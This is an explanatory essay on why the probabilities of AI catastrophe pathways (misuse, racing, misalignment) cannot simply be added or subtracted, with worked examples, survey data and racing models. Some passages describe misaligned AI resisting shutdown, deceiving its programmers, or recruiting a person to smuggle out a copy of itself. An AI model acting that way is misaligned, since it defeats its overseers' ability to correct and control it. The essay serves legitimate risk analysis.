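# Why the probabilities of AI catastrophe pathways cannot simply be added or subtracted

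## The three pathways, runtime search and the subtraction claim

People who estimate the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe often divide their estimate by cause: people misusing AI, developers and states racing one another, and misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. This breakdown seems to allow a simple subtraction. Suppose misalignment makes up 60% of the risk and needs runtime search, in which a system in use generates possible plans, predicts their outcomes and chooses the one that scores best. Then AI without runtime search would leave 40% of the risk.

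The 60% is an illustrative share of the total risk, not a probability of catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Misalignment's 60% share is then 6 percentage points, so under the subtraction claim, AI that does no runtime search would carry a 4% chance of catastrophe. If R is the risk before the change, R′ is the risk after it and s is misalignment's share, the claim is that R′/R, the surviving fraction, equals 1 − s. A forecaster can estimate s by thinking only about the world they expect, but estimating R′ requires thinking about a different world, in which AI does not search. The subtraction claim implies that they can skip this second step.

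### Catastrophe and the three pathways

For the subtraction claim, catastrophe means human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), reserves "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population from which recovery remains possible, and uses "existential" for unrecoverable harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, uses the much lower bar of "severe harm", meaning anything that would significantly harm humanity.

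The strict sense still covers several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, a civilizational collapse that survivors can never repair, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no say in where civilization is heading. Evidence of severe disruption is not yet evidence of any of these, according to the paper, since a financial collapse or a regional war leaves most of humanity alive and able to recover. A share of "AI risk" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes the forecaster had in mind. Misuse might account for a large part of the risk of a pandemic that kills millions and a much smaller part of the risk of extinction.

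A pathway is a causal route by which AI could lead to catastrophe. In the misuse pathway, people deliberately use AI to cause catastrophic harm or to seize power. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 13 people in a 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. If a group with the same aim used an AI system to help design a pathogen, that would be misuse. The system may work exactly as its user wants, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it may need very little autonomy. Shah and colleagues define misuse more narrowly, as use against the developer's intent. Their definition excludes a developer using its own system to seize power, which the wider definition includes.

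Racing is competition between developers or states that rewards speed over safety. For example, one company shortens its safety tests to release a model sooner, and its competitors shorten theirs to keep up. According to Grey and Segerie, they all end up spending less on safety than they would have liked, in roughly the same market positions as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, also warns that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of risk management. Giving racing its own probability alongside misuse and misalignment treats it as a separate source of risk, which is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, whereas Grey and Segerie class it as an amplifier that makes the other risks more likely and more severe.

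In the misalignment pathway, an AI system pursues aims, or follows learned tendencies, that its developers did not intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which developers train an agent to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training scores will be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to reach red things would competently navigate to the furniture. This would be harmless in a maze, but a catastrophe would require the same kind of mismatch in a system capable enough to gather resources and keep people from stopping it.

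The words "learned tendencies" matter in this definition because Shah and colleagues also count as misalignment some cases in which a model has picked up an "instinctive" bias toward harmful behavior, with no scheme behind it. If misalignment meant only pursuing a goal by planning, the link between misalignment and runtime search would hold almost by definition, and there would be little left to test.

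### What the percentages measure

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the percentages in a risk breakdown are degrees of belief, not measured frequencies like the accident rates a car insurer calculates for similar drivers. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard interpretation, in which a probability is a measure of how strongly an assessor believes something, given what they know. An assessor who says "10%" is about as confident that a catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

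Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when a Harvard University audience was asked an adapted version of this question before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. This is probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend such events. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 3%, while forecasters with strong track records gave it 0.38%. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues from this spread, and from the lack of any comparable past event, that governments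 should keep such estimates out of their decisions altogether.

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the problem is ignorance, which a single probability hides. If you have seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3. But the die could have anywhere from one to four stars, so the chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 2/3. Lohn thinks AI risk is like this die, with most of the uncertainty coming from the unseen faces and relatively little from the roll. If that is right, a forecaster who also says that 60% of the risk comes from misalignment is making a further guess about the faces nobody has seen.

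We can assess the subtraction claim even if every published estimate is worthless. Whether a 60% share for misalignment implies a surviving fraction of 40% depends on what else a person believes about how AI causes harm. Given those beliefs, logic can settle the question without any data on catastrophes.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In runtime search, a system generates possible actions or plans, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predicted outcomes, and acts on the best. A chess program that looks many moves ahead is the usual example. Hubinger and colleagues define an "optimizer" similarly, as a system that internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal workings, which its behavior alone does not reveal. For example, a bottle cap keeps water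 in the bottle very well without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching.

Machine-learning researchers distinguish between direct and amortized optimization. In direct optimization, a system computes the best response to each situation as it arises, as the chess engine does. In amortized optimization, most of the computation happens earlier. Training fits a function to a large stock of solved problems, and the system then applies that function to each new case. Building the stock of solutions takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses, much as a loan is repaid in installments.

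Chess offers a clean comparison because researchers can build a strong player with or without search during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, to score the legal moves in each position from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion scores and would have taken a single Stockfish process about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the scores. During a game, the network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the highest, without working through any sequence of moves and replies. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against human players in fast online games. That performance still relied on a lot of search, which Stockfish had done before the game to produce the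 training scores.

Searching during play still improved performance. In a tournament among programs, whose ratings are not directly comparable with human ratings, the transformer rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish used to train it rated 2711. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, rated 1777 with only its move-proposing network, 1992 with only its position-evaluating network, and 2470 when it also searched through possible continuations.

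The line between the two kinds of optimization is blurry. A network that estimates the value of every legal move and picks the highest is literally choosing among options by predicted outcome, though only one step deep. Ruoss and colleagues call it searchless because it explores no sequences of moves, and they also trained a version that outputs a move directly. Anyone who proposes to remove runtime search would have to say whether a one-step comparison counts as search.

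Many systems combine a learned function with runtime search. The strongest chess engines use a learned function to judge the positions their search reaches. A language model applies a learned function each time it produces a word, but reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can contain a plan, an objection to it and a better plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this use of extra computing power with significant gains in capability. This kind of search happens in the text the model writes, so there is no separate planning module that an engineer could switch off.

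### Why many writers tie danger to direct optimization

The usual argument is that a system that picks actions by their consequences can arrive at actions nobody foresaw. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that if developers block such an action, the system's next-best option may be a close variant. It also argues that resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers are useful steps toward many goals, so a capable enough planner may find them without being trained to do either. The entry adds that the ability to imagine a future and plan a way there is what made humans dangerous.

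Hubinger and colleagues worry especially that a system maximizing the wrong objective will take extreme actions, far outside what its developers had in mind. This is more worrying when conditions change after training. A planner can then work out new ways to serve its objective, and more computing power lets it search further and find behavior unlike anything it has shown before. An amortized system has only its learned function, which was fitted to past solutions. Many writers therefore expect its behavior to stay closer to what developers have already seen, although how far learned functions can generalize is an open question.

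*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces the danger to agency and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would keep general intelligence but lack goals of its own and the means to act on them. Like the subtraction claim, this proposal is meant to remove most of the danger by removing one property from AI, but lacking goals is not the same as lacking runtime search. Arbital is more doubtful, arguing that linking actions to consequences is also most of what would make advanced AI useful.

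### The four premises

To get from a 60% share to a surviving 40%, one has to assume four things.

1. The shares come from a breakdown without overlap, so that every possible catastrophe belongs to exactly one pathway. This is false if two pathways can be present in the same catastrophe, as they might be in a case that Shah and colleagues describe, where a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

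2. Misalignment catastrophes need runtime search. This is false if a system could cause one just by following tendencies it had learned, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues leave open when they remark in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary for the behavior they fear.

3. Removing search leaves the other pathways unchanged. This is false if the removal makes misuse or racing more dangerous or less so, just as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many techniques for reducing misalignment plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

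4. Search disappears everywhere. This is false if some developers keep it, or if people put it back themselves by asking a question-answering system for plans, comparing the answers and carrying out the best.

If all four premises hold and the pathways don't overlap, the illustrative 10% risk consists of 6 percentage points from misalignment and 4 from everything else. Misalignment catastrophes require search, and no system searches any longer, so the 6 points fall to zero. The other 4 points don't change, which leaves 40% of the original risk. If any of the four premises fails, the 40% no longer follows from the 60%, although it could still be right if one error happened to cancel another.

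## When pathway probabilities can be added

The subtraction claim's first premise is that every catastrophe belongs to exactly one pathway. If that is true, a forecaster can add up the pathways to get the total risk. If it isn't, the sum comes out too high, and the rule for combining two probabilities gives the size of the error:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Here A is a catastrophe in which misalignment is present, and B is one in which misuse is present. The last term, the overlap, is the probability that both are present in the same catastrophe. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts those catastrophes twice, so the rule subtracts the overlap once. Similarly, if 12 people in an office speak French and 8 speak German, then from 12 to 20 people speak at least one of the two, depending on how many speak both.

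Suppose a forecaster puts misalignment at 12% and misuse at 8%. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the other constructed examples below.) The total could be any of the following:

| How the pathways relate | Overlap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 20% |
| They are independent | 0.96% | 19.04% |
| Half of misuse catastrophes also involve misalignment | 4% | 16% |
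| Every misuse catastrophe also involves misalignment | 8% | 12% |

The total can't be lower than the larger of the two probabilities or higher than their sum. So a forecaster who publishes just the 12% and the 8% has committed only to a total between 12% and 20%.

### Exclusive and independent pathways

Two events are mutually exclusive if they can't both happen, as a single playing card can't be both a heart and a spade. They are independent if learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, as with two coin tosses. Independent events can both happen, with a probability equal to the product of their individual probabilities. If the two pathways were independent, this would be 12% × 8% = 0.96%. The probabilities of independent risks therefore can't simply be added, though people who use "independent" loosely to mean "separate" sometimes conclude that they can.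 Mutually exclusive pathways are strongly dependent, since learning that a misalignment catastrophe had happened would cut the probability of a misuse catastrophe from 8% to zero.

The pathways are not mutually exclusive just because extinction can happen only once. If an engineered pandemic kills everyone in 2040, no misaligned system can do so in 2050, but a single extinction can still have two causes, as when a misaligned system recruits a human accomplice.

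It also makes the 8% ambiguous. It could be the chance that misuse will cause a catastrophe, or the chance that it would cause one if no other catastrophe happened first. On the second reading, the forecaster can't simply add the 8% to the 12%, even if no catastrophe has two causes, because the 8% includes some futures in which another catastrophe happens before misuse can cause one.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne face the same problem in *AI Survival Stories*, where they estimate the chance that humanity survives AI rather than the chance of catastrophe. They compare it to waiting on a desert island where two companies might each send a boat. You can only board one, and if both arrive, it doesn't matter which company gets the credit. To work out your chance of rescue, you need the chance that the first company sends a boat and the chance that the second sends one if the first doesn't.

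For catastrophes, this gives another way to write the addition rule:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

If the pathways are independent, the total is 12% + 88% × 8%, which is 19.04% again. The forecaster no longer has to estimate the overlap, but has to make a harder estimate about misuse, the probability of a misuse catastrophe in a world where misalignment doesn't cause one. If every misuse catastrophe involves misalignment, that probability is zero and the total is 12%.

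Cappelen and colleagues apply this method to four ways of surviving. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that lead them to leave humanity alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals. The paper multiplies the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of failing gets a 6.25% chance of destruction.

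The probability that each safeguard fails has to be estimated given that the earlier ones have failed. According to the paper, strategic conflict between AI systems and humanity would cause problems for both alignment and oversight. Suppose a forecaster thinks oversight would fail half the time in general but 80% of the time once alignment has failed. The chance of destruction is then 10%, not 6.25%. Ignoring a shared cause makes the risk look too low when combining safeguards, but it makes the total look too high when adding pathways, because the forecaster misses how often the pathways coincide.

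### Why racing does not belong in the sum

Misuse and misalignment describe how the damage happens. Racing, which Grey and Segerie class as an amplifier of the other risks, describes the conditions under which people build and release AI. If a company skips safety tests to beat a competitor and its misaligned system takes over, the race and the misalignment both help cause the same catastrophe.

Suppose the forecaster with 12% for misalignment and 8% for misuse now adds 10% for racing, because they think 7 points of the misalignment risk and 3 points of the misuse risk would result from a race. The three figures add up to 30%, but that counts the racing risk twice. If misalignment and misuse never coincide, the total is still 20%. A road-safety agency would make the same mistake if it counted crashes by adding those caused by ice to the totals for head-on collisions and cars leaving the road.

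Some racing catastrophes might involve neither of the other pathways. For example, a state that fears losing the race might launch a nuclear attack on its rival, with no AI system misbehaving and nobody using AI to cause the harm. A forecaster can add the probability of such cases to the sum, as long as they count only those cases. Calling them "racing" would be confusing, though, because most of the danger people associate with racing would be counted under the other pathways.

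A clearer way to include racing is to split the future according to whether a race happens:

P(catastrophe) = P(race) × P(catastrophe given race) + P(no race) × P(catastrophe given no race)

If a race has a 60% chance of happening, and the risk of catastrophe is 25% with a race and 12.5% without one, the total risk is 15% + 5% = 20%. The two terms can be added because a race either happens or doesn't. But the 15% is the chance that a race and a catastrophe both happen, and some of those catastrophes would have happened even without the race.

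### Small risks with a shared cause

When the risks are small, their product is tiny, so the overlap may make no practical difference. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Combining and Portraying Risks* (2019), a chapter of guidance on assessing the safety of American dams and levees, gives the rule of thumb that adding is accurate to within about 5% when the probabilities sum to less than about 0.1. If a dam could fail in two ways, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, the sum is 0.1 and the exact answer is 0.098.

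However, that exact answer assumes the pathways are independent. If the forecaster's figures were a hundred times smaller, misalignment would be 0.12% and misuse 0.08%. With independence, the overlap would be about one in a million, and the sum of 0.2% would be almost exactly right. But if every misuse catastrophe also involved misalignment, the total would be 0.12%, and the sum would be two-thirds too high, just as it was with the larger figures.

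The overlap equals P(B) × P(A given B). If the pathways are independent, P(A given B) equals P(A), so it shrinks as the risks shrink, but if they are strongly dependent, it can be close to 1 however small the risks are. The small-risk objection therefore holds for independent pathways, but a forecaster who uses it first has to estimate how often a misuse catastrophe would also involve misalignment.

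The Bureau of Reclamation gives an example of tiny risks with a large overlap. An earthquake of a size expected once in 50,000 years would have a 0.5 chance of breaching a dam by liquefying the soil in its embankment, and a 0.9 chance of breaching it by making its concrete section slide. In any one year, the first kind of breach has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the second about 1 in 56,000. Both have the same cause. Once the earthquake has struck, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so both happen about once in 111,000 years. If they were independent, both would happen in the same year only about once in 5.6 billion years.

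The guidance corrects the total by working inside the earthquake:

1. Add the two chances of a breach, given the earthquake: 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. This is impossible as a probability, but the engineers' estimates aren't at fault. It only means that the two failures must sometimes coincide.

2. Subtract the overlap: 1.4 − 0.45 = 0.95.

3. Multiply by the chance of the earthquake: the annual probability of a breach is 0.95/50,000, where simple addition gave 1.4/50,000. The correction removes 32% of the uncorrected figure.

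Step 2 assumes that the two failures are independent once the earthquake has happened. This is reasonable for a dam because the failures involve different mechanisms. When engineers don't know how closely failures are linked, they can still bound the total probability. In another of the Bureau's examples, an earthquake gives three parts of a dam chances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 of failing. If the failures are positively correlated, meaning that each makes the others more likely, the chance of at least one is between 0.3, if the other two parts fail only when the riskiest one does, and 0.496, if all three are independent. The guidance recommends using the upper bound unless the engineers know something specific about the correlation. Adding the three chances would give 0.6, which is above this range.

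Misalignment and misuse have shared causes too. Both need AI that is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether or when developers will build it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of such AI, and that if it arrives, misalignment has a 60% chance of leading to catastrophe and misuse a 40% chance, independently of each other. The overall probabilities are again 12% for misalignment and 8% for misuse. But the overlap is 20% × 60% × 40% = 4.8%, five times what it would be if the pathways were independent overall, so the total is 15.2%. If powerful AI were certain to arrive, the same 12% and 8% would give a total of 19.04%. So among forecasters who agree on the risk from each pathway, those who doubt that powerful AI will arrive have more reason to account for overlap than those who are sure it will.

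Positive correlation would put the total in this example between 12% and 19.04%. The total could be higher, up to 20%, if the pathways are negatively correlated, for instance because the methods that prevent misalignment make misuse easier.

The Bureau of Reclamation adds that even a 32% error rarely changes a decision about a dam, because engineers plot these risks on scales where each step is a factor of ten. Similarly, published estimates of the total risk from AI differ so much that it hardly matters whether one forecaster means 15% or 20%. The subtraction claim is more sensitive to such errors, because it depends on how the total divides between the pathways.

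### How overlap disappears from a breakdown

A breakdown whose shares add up to 100% can still hide a lot of overlap. The Bureau of Reclamation describes a method for dividing the overlap among failure modes in proportion to their separate probabilities. In the example with three failing parts, this method reduces the probabilities from 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.248, 0.083 and 0.165, which add up to 0.496.

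The forecaster gave misalignment 12% and misuse 8%. If the pathways never coincide, the total is 20%, and the method assigns 12 percentage points, or 60% of the total, to misalignment. If every misuse catastrophe also involves misalignment, the total is 12%, and the method assigns 7.2 points to misalignment and 4.8 to misuse. Misalignment's share is still 60%, even though every catastrophe now involves it.

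The forecaster could instead assign every mixed case to misalignment. With complete overlap, misalignment's share would then be 100% and misuse's would be 0%. So the same beliefs can produce a share of 60% or 100%, depending on how mixed cases are assigned, which forecasters seldom state.

### Three published breakdowns

Three breakdowns from 2021 and 2023 show how forecasters have handled overlap between pathways. They are old enough that their methods are now more useful than their numbers.

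In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. Adding these headline figures gives 88%, which is meaningless, because the first two are largely contained in the third. The estimates come from four pieces that don't overlap:

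| Outcome | Probability | Headline figures that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die within ten years | 11% | 22%, 20% and 46% |
| AI takeover without most people dying in that time | 11% | 22% and 46% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% | 20% and 46% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | 46% |

The 46% is the sum of 22%, 9% and 15%. These probabilities can be added because Christiano defined the 9% as additional to takeover and the 15% as additional to both. The sum still relies on an approximation, because most people dying isn't the same as a permanent catastrophe. Christiano acknowledged treating the two as about equally likely in the cases without a takeover. He also warned that the numbers have about half a significant figure and change from day to day.

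But these four categories are outcomes, so they show little about how pathways overlap. A race could lead to any of the four, and terrorists could deliberately release the system that takes over. We can't determine misalignment's share from the table without deciding how to classify such cases.

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide a probability of 100% among the ways it might have happened. Seventy-five replied. The options were three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, a war made possible by AI, misuse, and "other scenarios". For each of the five named scenarios, the median was between 10% and 12.5% and the mean was between 15% and 18%. For "other scenarios", the median was 20% and the mean was 25%.

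The medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, though the whole they describe should come to 100%. This happens because medians don't generally add, even when each respondent's answers do, not because of overlap. For the three takeover scenarios, the separate medians sum to at most 37.5%, but the median of respondents' combined answers was 50%. Means do add, so shares from a survey are better calculated from the means, or by totalling each person's answers before taking a median.

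The survey's definitions dealt with some of the overlap. Clarke and colleagues excluded from "misuse" any misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI, so these cases counted only as war. But they acknowledged that the scenarios were not completely mutually exclusive. Answers also varied widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

The third breakdown comes from an entry to a 2023 essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The entry estimates a 12% chance of existential catastrophe if, by 2070, developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any economically valuable cognitive task. About 6 percentage points come from people losing control of an AI system and about 6 from everything else, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

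The entry starts with a 26% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of any kind, recoverable or not. It then estimates that 22% of those catastrophes would be unrecoverable and involve loss of control, and that 23% would be unrecoverable but not involve loss of control. Multiplying each by 26% gives 5.7% and 6.0%. The 26% is unreliable because the entry gets it by dividing a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, which is correct only if no AI catastrophe can happen without AGI by 2070. But an error in the 26% would change both results by the same factor, so their ratio would stay the same.

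The two halves can be added because the entry assumes they are mutually exclusive. Mixed cases, such as a misaligned system that degrades public information until states fight a nuclear war, all count as loss of control. The 6% for everything else therefore covers only catastrophes without loss of control, and the chance of a catastrophe in which people misuse AI could be higher than 6%. The entry puts a 60% chance on intense competition at the start of its scenario tree, where it affects the later steps, rather than giving competition its own share. This is much like the split between a race and no race above.

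### Surveys from 2026

More recent surveys cover more people but don't divide catastrophe into mutually exclusive pathways. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, which is a far lower bar than extinction. If organizations and governments take no additional measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophe is 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, about 17% for misalignment and 16.6% for competitive dynamics.

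These risks resemble the three pathways, but adding their probabilities to get 55% would probably count some catastrophes more than once. The survey defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so many of the resulting catastrophes would presumably also fall under misalignment. The highest-rated risk, "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5%, explicitly covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

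Eighteen of the 24 risks have a probability of at least 10% and the other six are above 5%, so they add up to more than 210%, which cannot be a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 89%, but if they overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so the 24 averages come from different groups of people and don't describe any one person's beliefs.

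The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, divides catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years into those related to AI and all others. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent before taking the median, which avoids the problem of dividing one median by another, and found that experts attribute about two-thirds of the risk to AI.

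The remaining third covers only futures in which a catastrophe without AI happens and an AI-related one doesn't, so it is not the overall chance of a catastrophe without AI. The forecasters also disagreed about whether the division makes sense. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a smaller share regarded the main non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right.

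## How racing raises the risk of misalignment and misuse

Racing mostly does its damage by making misalignment and misuse more likely. The earlier split between futures with and without a race also works for misalignment alone, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(misalignment) = P(misalignment | race) × P(race) + P(misalignment | no race) × P(no race)

The forecaster in the earlier examples gave misalignment 12%, misuse 8% and a race 60%. Suppose, again for illustration, they think both risks are twice as high with a race as without one. Misalignment is 15% with a race and 7.5% without, and misuse is 10% with a race and 5% without. The overall probability of misalignment is then 15% × 60% + 7.5% × 40% = 12%, and the same calculation gives 8% for misuse. If the two pathways never coincide, preventing the race would seem to cut the total from 20% to 12.5%.

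That last step assumes that the race causes the whole difference, but futures with a race may be more dangerous for other reasons. If powerful AI turns out to be easy to build, for example, more developers will compete to build it, and there will be less time to learn how to align it, even if they all cooperate. To judge how much of the difference racing causes, the forecaster needs an account of what competition makes developers do.

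### How competition squeezes safety work

Developers race because they expect to gain from finishing first. A company might gain a dominant share of the market, and a state might gain enough of a lead to take control over everyone else, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a decisive strategic advantage. Safety work takes time that could go into winning. A developer that skips a month of testing keeps the whole month's head start, while everyone shares the extra risk of catastrophe, so every developer in the race has an incentive to skip testing.

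Faster development also leaves less time for alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the pace of AI development. Each generation of AI systems would be replaced in half the time, so researchers would have half as long to study it and use it in their work. They would probably know less about safety at every level of capability.

A race makes even completed safety work less useful. Much of this work tests whether a system has dangerous abilities or hidden aims, and a bad result helps little if competition pushes the developer to release the system anyway.

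### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

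A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all n teams have the same safety level and one of them considers a small cut, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

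s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. Safety rises with μ, because a team gains little by cutting corners when the teams differ greatly in ability.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 2, the formulas give these illustrative risks of disaster:

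| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because it lets teams see when risks are worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, as does a leader that can see a rival close behind. But when enmity is low and μ is small, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

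The percentages come from a made-up scale on which gaining one unit of safety means losing one unit of capability, so they don't measure the real risk. The model does show that a race can produce a disaster that every team wants to avoid, even when no one is irrational or misinformed.

### What the 2026 models add

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low enough. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by not racing. At risk levels in between, the firms might race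 or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. The two models differ on the effect of information because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't respond to what they learn about a rival's later behavior. Whether openness would make a real race safer therefore depends partly on whether developers could react to one another in time.

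Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about whether danger deters racing. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it. Waiting doesn't protect a side from its rival's mistakes, so the harm from a catastrophe cancels out when that side compares deploying with waiting. The prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore doesn't slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses lets safety catch up, which lowers the risk for both firms. The two models differ on whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who would cause it.

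Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much racing could change the risk of catastrophe. Gan considers three labs developing AI from when it automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control, which Gan interprets as misalignment.

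In the model, labs that race spend 50% of their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule instead sets the same share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff, they finish in 69 months and the risk is 6%. The 75% is an assumption from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), so the model doesn't show that racing would add 69 percentage points of risk in reality.

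Gan separates two reasons why the labs go so fast. They are competing for a commercial prize, and each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The model can remove either or both:

| Do labs compete for the prize? | How much of the danger it adds does each lab count? | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A third | 75% |
| No | A third | 12% |
| Yes | All of it | 33% |
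| No (common rule) | All of it | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 points of the 69-point gap, but removing it when the labs already count all the danger closes only 27. The contest's share of the gap is therefore 91% or 39%, depending on the order, and Gan reports the average, 65%. That average falls to 44% when the assumed risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%. There is no single correct share because the two causes strengthen each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed.

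Labs in this model also respond to better safety by going faster. If every lab has to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the racing labs increase the share for capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule, the risk would be 4%. More competitors also raise the risk, from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed, and that above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

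Gan's results depend heavily on the assumption that safety knowledge builds up over time. Slower development gives researchers longer to learn, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months. If researchers learned nothing in that time, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the labs.

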